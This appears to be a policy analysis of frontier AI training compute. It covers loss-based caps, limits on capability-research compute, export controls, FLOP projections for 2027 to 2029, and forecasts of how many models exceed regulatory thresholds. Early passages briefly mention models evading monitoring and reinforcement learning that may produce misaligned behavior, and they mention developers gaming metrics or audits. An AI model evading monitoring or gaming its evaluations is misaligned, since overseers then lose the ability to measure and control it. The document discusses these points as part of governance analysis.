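Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but gives three reasons not to rely on them alone. The most important is that loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison Kaplan makes with OpenAI's own models:

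| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

The second objection is that a developer can cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, a developer could change training to make the loss figure worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. The third is that companies would respond to a cap on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which models train)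 and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

The data strongly support the first objection. Reinforcement learning may already make up most of the growth in large runs by 2028, because fresh text is getting scarce. If a loss limit held pretraining back as well, developers would have even more reason to use their chips for later stages of training, so total training compute could keep growing 4x a year under the limit.

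Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict, and Davidmanheim points out that this would make Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit than it is. Developers could largely fix this by measuring loss per character on the same hidden text, but they would have to trust whoever held the text.

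Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would give regulators a better picture of danger than loss does, but a developer could use any amount of compute if its model passed.

### Restricting compute for capability research

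Dean and Larsen propose limiting how companies use their chips. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing and raises the share for serving customers to 51 percent. Capability research here includes training better models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating training data, and using AI internally for any of these.

That is a 3.3-fold cut, but a company whose total computing grew 4x a year would regain its old amount within about 10 months unless the permitted share kept falling. The largest run might not shrink, because OpenAI needs only about 2 percent of its estimated 7 million H100-equivalents for a run the size of the largest known one, well within the permitted 20 percent. Experiments would be cut most, which would slow the discovery of better algorithms. The proposal is therefore better at slowing progress in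 capabilities than at limiting the size of training runs.

Checking compliance would require logging every job on every chip, including who ran it, for how long and on what data. An auditor would compare the logs with the published totals, and the company would describe a random sample of the projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method couldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, for example by renting outside chips or mislabeling research. They think additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing, OpenAI could hide about 420,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 1.4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, almost three times the largest known run.

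Monitoring large clusters from outside has a similar weakness. backslashN describes a plan that would let researchers publish new algorithms safely, because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to put them to dangerous use. But if some frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP, 29,000 H100s are enough to train one in 100 days. Such a cluster would draw about 50 MW and hold about 0.05 percent of the AI computing sold worldwide. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, about 5,000 H100s could produce the same result a year later. Inspectors might still find the largest runs, but they would struggle to show that nobody was training a dangerous model.

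### Competition

If only one company waits, the world's largest training run may not get any smaller. xAI holds the record so far, and a delay at Anthropic would not stop xAI, OpenAI or Google. The company that waits would also lose ground to its competitors. According to Amodei, American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a year's delay would use up all of it.

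Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes the rest of the answer to the China objection: the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and it has other ways to slow China down. Amodei asks Congress to pass three chip bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), called for coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

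Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude would take AI from the start of rapid self-improvement to a critical level, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. The criticism seems right about the voluntary step, which Amodei also describes as small and experimental. It applies less to the capability thresholds, but no company has to obey those yet.

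### Chip rules and Chinese developers

Export controls affect compute more directly than any of these proposals, though only for some developers. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, so they did not have to import them. A US rule aimed at this practice took effect on November 19 and requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

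The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each release used twice as much compute as the last, Moonshot's training compute would then grow 2x a year instead of 4x, and after three years it would be an eighth of what it would have been.

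China as a whole would still have enough chips for a large run. If it received about 10 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it had 2 million, and a run of 5×10^26 FLOP would use 7 percent of them for 100 days. But many companies share those chips, and an on-trend run at the end of 2028 would need 2.3 million H100s in BF16, more than this estimate for the whole country at the end of 2025. Chinese developers could match today's largest run, but the rule makes it much harder for any one of them to keep up with the trend in 2028 and 2029, unless domestic production grows very fast or the government pools chips from several companies.

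The rule should have little effect on the world's largest training run, since an American company is likely to carry it out. The rule could help American companies slightly, because foreign data centers that lose Chinese customers will look for new ones.

Better algorithms limit how far chip controls can hold Chinese models back. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer with a quarter of a rival's compute can match the rival's model about nine months later, provided it learns the same methods.

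## A worked projection for 2027, 2028 and 2029

There are two ways to project the largest training run. One extends the growth trend from a past run. The other takes the electric power a developer could give to one run and converts it into FLOP. The trend reflects how companies have behaved, while the power calculation estimates how large a run they could carry out.

### Projecting from the trend

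Four growth rates are worth comparing:

- 2.5x is the current growth in sales of AI computing capacity.
- 3.2x is roughly what frontier runs would manage if they stopped getting longer.
- 4x is the long-run trend.
- 5x is the rate for language models since 2020.

The projection starts from either 3×10^26 or 5×10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, or from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. The mid-2025 start assumes that companies have continued the trend since Grok 4 without disclosing it.

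| Starting point | End of | 2.5x a year | 3.2x | 4x | 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^26, end of 2026 | 2027 | 7.5×10^26 | 9.6×10^26 | 1.2×10^27 | 1.5×10^27 |
| | 2028 | 1.9×10^27 | 3.1×10^27 | 4.8×10^27 | 7.5×10^27 |
| | 2029 | 4.7×10^27 | 9.8×10^27 | 1.9×10^28 | 3.8×10^28 |
| 5×10^26, end of 2026 | 2027 | 1.3×10^27 | 1.6×10^27 | 2.0×10^27 | 2.5×10^27 |
| | 2028 | 3.1×10^27 | 5.1×10^27 | 8.0×10^27 | 1.3×10^28 |
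| | 2029 | 7.8×10^27 | 1.6×10^28 | 3.2×10^28 | 6.3×10^28 |
| 5×10^26, mid-2025 | 2027 | 4.9×10^27 | 9.2×10^27 | 1.6×10^28 | 2.8×10^28 |
| | 2028 | 1.2×10^28 | 2.9×10^28 | 6.4×10^28 | 1.4×10^29 |
| | 2029 | 3.1×10^28 | 9.4×10^28 | 2.6×10^29 | 7.0×10^29 |

At 4x growth a year, the mid-2025 projection, often quoted at mid-year, reaches 8×10^27 FLOP in mid-2027, 3.2×10^28 in mid-2028 and 1.3×10^29 in mid-2029. At 2.5x a year, it reaches about 3×10^27, 8×10^27 and 2×10^28 on the same dates.

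The highest projection for the end of 2029 is 150 times the lowest. At 4x yearly growth, the highest starting point gives a result 13 times that of the lowest. With the middle starting point, the fastest growth rate gives a result eight times that of the slowest.

The mid-2025 start is the least likely of the three. At 4x a year, it implies someone has already completed a run of about 4×10^27 FLOP. In BF16, that run would have taken all of Stargate Abilene for nearly four months. Nesov's latest guess for the run Anthropic has delayed to January is 1.5×10^27 FLOP, an oddly small next step for a leading company if a rival had already done 4×10^27.

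The one argument for it rests on *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, in which Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run uses about 2.5 percent of installed AI computing while under way. The same share of the 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 would be 1.3 million, enough for 4×10^27 FLOP in three months. The largest known run would need only 0.3 percent of the 53 million. Either the largest run's share has fallen sharply or the public record is incomplete, and Anthropic's disclosure makes a fall more believable. The middle start is therefore the best basis for a projection.

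### Converting gigawatts to FLOP

The hardware method multiplies five numbers:

training compute = gigawatts of IT power × processor dies per gigawatt × peak FLOP/s per die × utilization × seconds

Nvidia puts two dies in each Blackwell package and 72 packages in a rack, so a rack has 144 dies. It draws 140 to 180 kW, and networking can add another 10 percent. One gigawatt can therefore run between 730,000 and 930,000 dies. With 800,000 dies, about the number at Abilene, a 90-day run in FP8 at 40 percent utilization gives:

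8×10^5 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 6.2×10^27 FLOP

Two outside figures support this result. *Slowdown After 2028* projected that Abilene would have 400,000 to 500,000 packages with a combined BF16 speed of about 1.1×10^21 FLOP/s. Over 90 days that comes to 3.4×10^27 FLOP, slightly more than half the FP8 figure of 6.2×10^27, as expected. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 824 MW, so a full gigawatt of the same equipment could do about 7.5×10^27 FLOP in FP8, which makes our figure a little cautious.

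Nvidia's Rubin racks draw about 225 kW each, so one gigawatt can power roughly 580,000 dies, including their networking. That equals 2.5 million H100-equivalents, the same computing per gigawatt that Epoch projects for Meta's Hyperion site at the end of 2029. The next table gives the result of a 90-day run on one gigawatt of each chip.

| Chip | Dies per gigawatt | Peak FLOP/s per die (FP8 / BF16) | Run in FP8 (FLOP) | Run in BF16 (FLOP) |
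|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 730,000 | 2×10^15 / 1×10^15 | 4.5×10^27 | 2.3×10^27 |
| Blackwell | 800,000 | 2.5×10^15 / 1.25×10^15 | 6.2×10^27 | 3.1×10^27 |
| Rubin | 580,000 | 8.75×10^15 / 2×10^15 | 1.6×10^28 | 3.6×10^27 |

A gigawatt of Rubin chips does 2.5 times as much FP8 training as a gigawatt of Blackwell chips, but only about 15 percent more BF16 training. A developer that stays with BF16 will therefore get little more from each gigawatt in 2029 than it does now.

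Nesov's earlier forecasts assumed that one training run would use 1 GW of Blackwell chips for a 2027 model, 3 GW of Blackwell chips for a 2028 model and 5 GW of Rubin chips for a 2029 model. The table below shows how the number format and the length of the run change the results.

| Cluster | FP8, 3 months | BF16, 3 months | FP8, 6 months | FP8, 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW of Blackwell | 6.2×10^27 | 3.1×10^27 | 1.2×10^28 | 4.1×10^27 |
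| 3 GW of Blackwell | 1.9×10^28 | 9.3×10^27 | 3.7×10^28 | 1.2×10^28 |
| 5 GW of Rubin | 7.9×10^28 | 1.8×10^28 | 1.6×10^29 | 5.3×10^28 |

The two-month column shows that if the chips arrive a month late and the developer keeps its original end date, the run gets a third less compute. Two months may also be the normal length, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training runs have settled at around that.

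Late delivery can also leave a developer with older chips. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicts that the larger Rubin Ultra systems Nvidia announced for 2027 will probably be only partly in place in 2028, and that most will follow in 2029. A run that ends in 2029 should therefore be planned around ordinary Rubin chips. If those were late too, and the developer filled its 5 GW with Blackwell, an FP8 run would shrink from 7.9×10^28 to 3.1×10^28 FLOP. A BF16 run would shrink only from 1.8×10^28 to 1.6×10^28 FLOP.

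### How far the two methods disagree

The next table compares the hardware results with the 4x trend from the middle starting point.

| Year | 4x trend, end of year | Hardware in FP8 | Hardware in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2×10^27 | 3.1 times the trend | 1.6 times |
| 2028 | 8×10^27 | 2.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2029 | 3.2×10^28 | 2.5 times | 0.6 times |

The gap is wider than in the year-end comparison, because the runs could finish earlier in the year. Nesov sized each run by the power a company would have at the end of the previous year, so the 2027 run could finish in spring 2027. At the start of each year, the trend is a quarter of its year-end value, and the FP8 hardware figures are about 10 times the trend.

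For 2027, the number format explains a factor of two, and the share of the company's power that goes to one run explains the remaining factor of six. Nesov assumed that a leading company would have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026, 10 GW at the end of 2027 and 17 GW at the end of 2028, and would use about 30 percent of it to pretrain one model. A three-month run of 5×10^26 FLOP in BF16 needs 0.16 GW of Blackwell chips, or less than 5 percent of such a company's power.

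If the share were 10 percent instead, the run would get about 0.35 GW for 2027, 1 GW for 2028 and 1.7 GW for 2029. In FP8, that would yield 2.2×10^27, 6.2×10^27 and 2.7×10^28 FLOP, all within 25 percent of the trend's year-end values. To stay on the 4x trend, companies would need to put a larger share of their chips into one run than they seem to now, though not most of them, and by 2029 they would also need to use FP8.

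### Published forecasts

Published forecasts for 2027 range from 1.5×10^27 to 4×10^28 FLOP, though they don't all measure the same thing.

| Forecast | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, for *AI 2027* | 2×10^28 in March, 4×10^28 by December | | | All training, 16-bit |
| Nesov's earlier series | 6×10^27 | 2×10^28 | 8×10^28 | Pretraining, FP8 |
| Nesov's new guess for Anthropic | 1.5×10^27 | | | Pretraining, BF16 |
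| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | | | 10^29 "by 2030" | All training, any format |

**AI 2027.** Dean multiplied the world's stock of AI chips by the leading company's share of them and by the share of its chips used for training. For the run ending in March 2027, the stock was 38 million H100-equivalents and the shares were 14 percent and 36 percent, which gives the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s for training. Over 11 months at about 35 percent utilization, they would do 2×10^28 FLOP. In the scenario, the company then trains the same model further, adding 10^28 FLOP by August and another 10^28 by December.

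Dean's forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents available worldwide at the end of 2026 was, if anything, too low, since current estimates of sales are about 53 million. The scenario's training totals are high because its runs are very long and a large share of compute goes to training. An 11-month run does almost four times as much as a three-month run on the same chips. The scenario's runs grow about 4x a year, from 10^27 FLOP in May 2025 to 4×10^28 in December 2027, so growth is not the main difference. But they start from a high base, as 10^27 was already twice Grok 4's estimated compute.

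Dean's total also includes reinforcement learning. By Dean's 2026 breakdown, about 40 percent of the total, or 8×10^27 FLOP, would be pretraining. That is between two and three times Nesov's earlier figure for 2027, after halving Nesov's figure to convert it from FP8 to BF16.

In Nesov's forecast, training compute grows 3.3x from 2027 to 2028 and 4x from 2028 to 2029, with much of the 2029 growth coming from Rubin's FP8 speed. Growth then slows sharply, with compute reaching only 10^29 in 2030 and 2.2×10^29 in 2031, because Nesov expects a leading company's power to grow by about 40 to 65 percent a year after 2028.

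In a recent reply to backslashN, Nesov cut the compute estimate for Anthropic's next run fourfold. The switch to BF16 accounts for a factor of two, and less hardware or a shorter run accounts for the other. The reply gives no new figures for later years, but the same changes would reduce the 2028 estimate to about 5×10^27 FLOP and the 2029 estimate to about 9×10^27 FLOP. The 2029 estimate would fall ninefold because Rubin loses so much speed in BF16. Compute would then grow about 2.5x a year from 2027 to 2029, no faster than chip sales.

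That is probably too pessimistic for 2029. When FP8 was only twice as fast as BF16, a developer could reasonably avoid the risk of training in a coarser format. With Rubin, staying in BF16 means giving up more than three-quarters of the available speed, so developers will have a strong reason to make FP8 work, at least for part of each run. The cut also concerns only one company, and others may train with more compute.

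*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives a lower forecast for hardware, with the largest training systems drawing 2 GW in 2028 and 5 GW between 2029 and 2031. With Blackwell chips, 2 GW would give 1.2×10^28 FLOP in FP8 or 6×10^27 in BF16, close to the 4x trend. The paper estimates that a 5 GW system would cost $50 billion or more a year, for a company spending $100 billion a year on all its computing. OpenAI is already spending $50 billion this year, so money alone shouldn't delay such a system until 2031.

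Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends growth of 4x to 5x a year to reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030, on about 10 GW. It treats the clusters needed through 2028 as already "priced in", meaning that companies have shown they are willing to pay for them. The forecast requires slower growth than that rate suggests, because going from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP to 10^29 is a 200-fold increase, or 2.9x a year over five years. Epoch's description of 10^29 as 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models is correct only for a model of 10^26 FLOP.

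"By 2030" could mean the start or the end of that year. If it means the start, the forecast is about three times the 3.2×10^28 FLOP that the middle trend gives for the end of 2029. If it means the end, the middle trend reaches 1.3×10^29 FLOP, which is close to the forecast. The power figure is plausible in either case, because ten gigawatts of Rubin chips could do 1.6×10^29 FLOP in three months in FP8, or 10^29 FLOP in a little over eight months in BF16.

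### Which constraint binds first

Dividing each on-trend run by the output of one gigawatt gives the IT power it needs for three months.

| Run at the end of | Compute (FLOP) | Blackwell, BF16 | Blackwell, FP8 | Rubin, BF16 | Rubin, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2×10^27 | 0.6 GW | 0.3 GW | 0.6 GW | 0.1 GW |
| 2028 | 8×10^27 | 2.6 GW | 1.3 GW | 2.2 GW | 0.5 GW |
| 2029 | 3.2×10^28 | 10 GW | 5.1 GW | 8.9 GW | 2.0 GW |

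**In 2027, the main limit should be the developer's own priorities.** Several existing sites have more than 0.6 GW, so neither chips nor power should prevent a run of 2×10^27 FLOP. A developer would have to take the chips from customers and experiments, and it might delay the run for safety work, as Anthropic is doing. At 1.5×10^27 FLOP, Anthropic's next run would bring the record for training compute most of the way to the fourfold trend by spring. A run of 6×10^27 FLOP would need nearly all of a site like Colossus 2, which has three users.

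In 2028, an on-trend run in BF16 would need 2.2 to 2.6 GW, and the largest site Epoch expects that year, Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2.3 GW. The run would take essentially the whole site, so any delay there would force the developer to combine sites, train for longer or use FP8. With FP8, the site is large enough, and the company's priorities remain the main limit. The 3 GW cluster in Nesov's series would take all of both Fairwater Wisconsin and Fairwater Atlanta.

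In 2029, the supply of chips could limit growth. The largest training run on the trend would need only 2 GW if it used FP8 on Rubin chips, and one or two planned sites could provide that. But the developer's other work will also need more chips, and by late 2028 OpenAI and Anthropic could run out of chips to take from other buyers. To stay on trend, a developer would then have to use a growing share of its own chips for its largest run.

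In BF16, a shortage of powered sites would stop the trend before a shortage of chips did. The run would need nearly 9 GW, more than twice the combined IT power that Hyperion, Prometheus and Cedar Rapids should have at the end of 2029. A single new campus is unlikely to close the gap. Epoch AI quotes the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, as saying that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

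Combining these limits with the two methods gives the following projection for the largest run completed by the end of each year.

| End of | Low (FLOP) | Central (FLOP) | High (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.3×10^27 | 2×10^27 | 6×10^27 |
| 2028 | 3×10^27 | 8×10^27 | 2×10^28 |
| 2029 | 8×10^27 | 2.4×10^28 | 8×10^28 |

The low column assumes growth of 2.5x a year from 5×10^26 FLOP. The high column assumes that a company uses about 30 percent of its power for one FP8 training run. The central column grows 4x a year through 2028 and 3x in 2029, when longer runs will probably have stopped adding to growth and chips will be harder to get. These are scenarios, not statistical intervals. Starting from 3×10^26 FLOP would lower the low and central columns by 40 percent. A severe funding shock or a binding legal limit could push the result below the low column.

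The central figure for 2029, 2.4×10^28 FLOP, is three-quarters of what uninterrupted fourfold yearly growth would give. If developers trained entirely in BF16, reaching it would take almost 7 GW of Rubin GPUs running for three months, and 10^28 to 1.5×10^28 FLOP would be more realistic.

### Common mistakes

Most errors in projections like these come from multiplying or comparing numbers that don't belong together.

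| Mistake | Example | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing number formats | Comparing a Rubin run in FP8 with a trend in BF16 | 4.4x (2x for Blackwell) |
| Confusing dies with packages | Multiplying 800,000 Blackwell dies by a whole package's speed | 2x |
| Counting site power as IT power | Treating a 1 GW site as 1 GW of computing equipment | 1.3x |
| Counting announced capacity as built | Using all of an advertised 19 GW when about 7 GW is likely by the end of 2029 | 2.7x |
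| Giving a whole fleet to one run | Converting all of a company's power instead of a tenth | 10x |
| Confusing dates | Reading a mid-year figure as a year-end figure, at 4x growth | 2x |

It is easy to confuse Blackwell dies with packages, because an unlabeled figure of 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s could be either the FP8 speed of one die or the BF16 speed of a package.

These errors mostly push the estimate in the same direction, so they compound. Suppose a company advertises 10 GW of Rubin sites for 2029. Converting the full 10 GW at FP8 speed gives a three-month run of 1.6×10^29 FLOP, which would put the company above the trend. But if its projects are at the same stages as those in the 19 GW example, probably only 3.7 GW will be running by the end of 2029. That leaves 2.8 GW for computing equipment, and one run using a tenth of it would get 0.28 GW. In BF16, that run comes to about 10^27 FLOP, less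 than 1 percent of the first estimate.

A projection can also be too low. Nesov's figures cover only pretraining, and reinforcement learning could double the total or more. A projection based on a single site also leaves out any reinforcement learning done elsewhere.

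## Counting the models above 10^26 FLOP

The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies them above 10^26. The number of models above each threshold determines how much work regulators have. The largest training run passed 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and in the central projection the largest run will be 240 times that size by the end of 2029. By then, many ordinary models will also be above 10^26.

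### What each threshold triggers

| Law | Applies to developers of models above | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft |
| SB 53, every frontier developer | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | 10^26 FLOP, and revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

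The EU duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start fining companies a year later. A model above 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute that it considers equally capable.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The National Law Review reports that it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. The law sets no safety standard. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to say whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

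New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 FLOP to decide which models needed export controls, but the Trump administration dropped the framework.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They started from the total computing available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes:

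1. **Total computing.** The training compute of notable models had grown 6.3x a year, while Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* implied 3.4x for all AI work. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight, which produces about 4.1x.
2. **Training.** They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the next two years.
3. **The largest run.** They assumed it would take between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training compute. GPT-3 took 46 percent in 2020, while the largest model of 2022 took 15 percent.
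4. **The other models.** From 2017 to 2023, each size class got roughly ten times as much compute in total as the class of models a tenth the size. They assumed this would continue.
5. **The count.** They drew random models in each size class until its compute ran out, then counted those above each threshold. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

The third step greatly affects the count. If the largest run takes half of all training compute, at most two models can be that large, but if it takes 5 percent, there could be 20. Kumar and Manning favored lower shares for future years because they expected more companies to train at the frontier.

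The table gives their median for the total number of models released by each date, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 117 (76 to 201) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0 to 5) | 10 (1 to 20) | 27 (9 to 56) |
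| 10^28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (0 to 8) |

When they applied the method to 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell inside the 90 percent range. That is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from those years and some of the ranges were very wide (such as 36 to 128 models above 10^23 in 2023). The result for 2024, which they left out of the fit, is more encouraging. The method gave 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 24.

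These totals are not a count of the models regulated by the EU. Some Chinese models are never offered in Europe, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. The forecast also leaves out modified versions of existing models, even though a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may acquire duties of its own.

### Epoch AI's three scenarios

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead with the largest training run. Epoch estimated that run's compute by multiplying the money invested in the largest cluster by the computing power each dollar buys and by the length of the run. It then took the historical distribution of models' training compute below the record, adjusted it to match the number of models expected near the top, and sampled as many models as it expected developers to release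 that year.

Epoch varied three of its inputs to make a conservative, a median and an aggressive scenario. The first three rows below show those inputs, and the last two show the results.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the record's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
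| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch also gave each scenario an 80 percent interval to cover uncertainty in the other three inputs: chip price-performance, run length and the spread of compute across models. The spread matters most. Using the pattern from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by up to a factor of two.

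The median scenario assumes that past trends continue, with the compute used in the largest training run growing 4.6x a year. In this scenario, there are about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026 and 80 at the start of 2028. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2028, compared with 2027 in the aggressive scenario and 2029 in the conservative one.

The aggressive scenario is hard to believe for 2030. Epoch calculated that training all the models in that scenario would take about 700 GW, seven times the world AI capacity Epoch expected by then. The median scenario would need about 50 GW, which is possible but would leave only half of that capacity for everything else.

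Epoch counts training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built on it count as one. It also counts only "notable" models, which leaves out many smaller ones. At the time, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 were notable and had a compute estimate. The notability requirement makes little difference near the frontier, where nearly every model is notable. It will matter more for the 10^26 count by 2029, when a model of that size will be far below the record.

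The two studies' medians for the end of 2026, 24 and 30 models, are close. This is only mildly reassuring, because both studies rely on Epoch's database of notable models and assume that its past patterns will continue.

### Why the count rises so fast

Two size classes contain the same number of models if the larger class gets ten times as much compute in total and each of its models takes ten times as much to train. Kumar and Manning's median is about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the record. So suppose developers release 15 models a year in every tenfold range below the record, and the record grows 4x a year. Fourfold growth covers 0.6 of a tenfold range on a log scale, so the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises by nine each year.

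| Years after the record passes the threshold | Record ÷ threshold | New models above it that year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 54 |
| 4 | 256 | 36 | 90 |

Kumar and Manning's median counts of models above 10^26 FLOP are 7, 24, 47 and 81, so this simple arithmetic reproduces most of their result. The total grows roughly with the square of time, more slowly than compute does.

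If compute grew 2.5x a year instead of 4x, the largest training run after four years would be 85 percent smaller, but the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would fall only by a third, to 60. Halving the number of models released in each range would alone reduce the total to 45. For a regulator, the number of large models that companies choose to train therefore matters more than whether the largest run stays on trend.

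### The forecasts against the record so far

Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch count of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP as of April 2025, including six released in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, within the forecast range of 32 to 64.

There is less evidence for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. Among the models known by mid-2025, Epoch's individual estimates put three above that threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The forecasts' medians for the end of that year were 7 and about 10. Since then, the leading companies have not disclosed most of their training compute totals, so a low public count could mean few large models or few disclosures.

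The estimate for Claude Opus 4 may be too high, since Nesov's revised figure for the Opus 4 models is half as large and below 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure covers only 2026 releases, so it doesn't show which figure is right. Without Claude Opus 4, the count falls to xAI's two Grok models, which would still be above the threshold if their estimates were three times too high.

A count based on Nesov's earlier figure for the Opus 4 models would need a larger correction. Using the revised guesses in Nesov's reply to backslashN would remove four or five releases from that count, or perhaps only one or two entries if it followed Epoch's rule of counting training runs.

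The true number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 is probably nearer 10 than 30. xAI has two, and Anthropic may have two or three among Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5. OpenAI, Google and Meta could have about five between them. This is a guess about undisclosed figures, but it matches Epoch's conservative scenario and is just below Kumar and Manning's range.

The next table starts from 10 and applies the arithmetic above to the central projection for the largest run (2×10^27, 8×10^27 and 2.4×10^28 FLOP).

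| Total above 10^26 by the end of | 15 models a year per tenfold range | Half as many | Kumar and Manning's median | Epoch's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 20 | 47 | 80 |
| 2028 | 60 | 35 | 81 | |
| 2029 | 95 | 50 | | 235 |

An estimate of 35 to 60 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 seems reasonable. The count for 2029 is less certain because many more companies will be able to afford a training run this large. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs around $140 million at $2 per H100-hour, and if chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49x a year, it will cost about $42 million in three years. Better algorithms push the count down, since a company that can get the same result with 10^25 FLOP has less reason to spend even $42 million.

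### Raising the threshold or tying it to the record

As the count rises, a fixed threshold covers more models that are far from the frontier. The law firm Orrick warned of this "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), soon after SB 53 passed. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators update thresholds as technology changes and use other measures alongside them. The EU can raise or lower its threshold. Regulators could instead keep the threshold fixed, hire more staff and give lighter duties to developers of less risky models.

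Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold tied to the largest existing model. Every three months, for example, a regulator could identify that model and cover any new model trained with more than a tenth of its compute. In their median forecast, the number of models covered would then stay at about 14 to 16 a year, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35, so a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

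But the regulator would have to know how much compute the largest training run used, which companies mostly keep secret. A single very large run could also exempt everyone else from the rules. If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, new models below 10^27 FLOP would no longer be covered, though they would be as dangerous as before.

### Lowering it to 10^25

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns of the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold will miss models that are just as powerful but took less compute to train. It says algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a tenfold saving would take more than four years, but at the sixfold yearly rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it would take 15 months. SB 53 became law about 14 months ago, so at the sixfold rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP then takes little more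 than 10^25 now.

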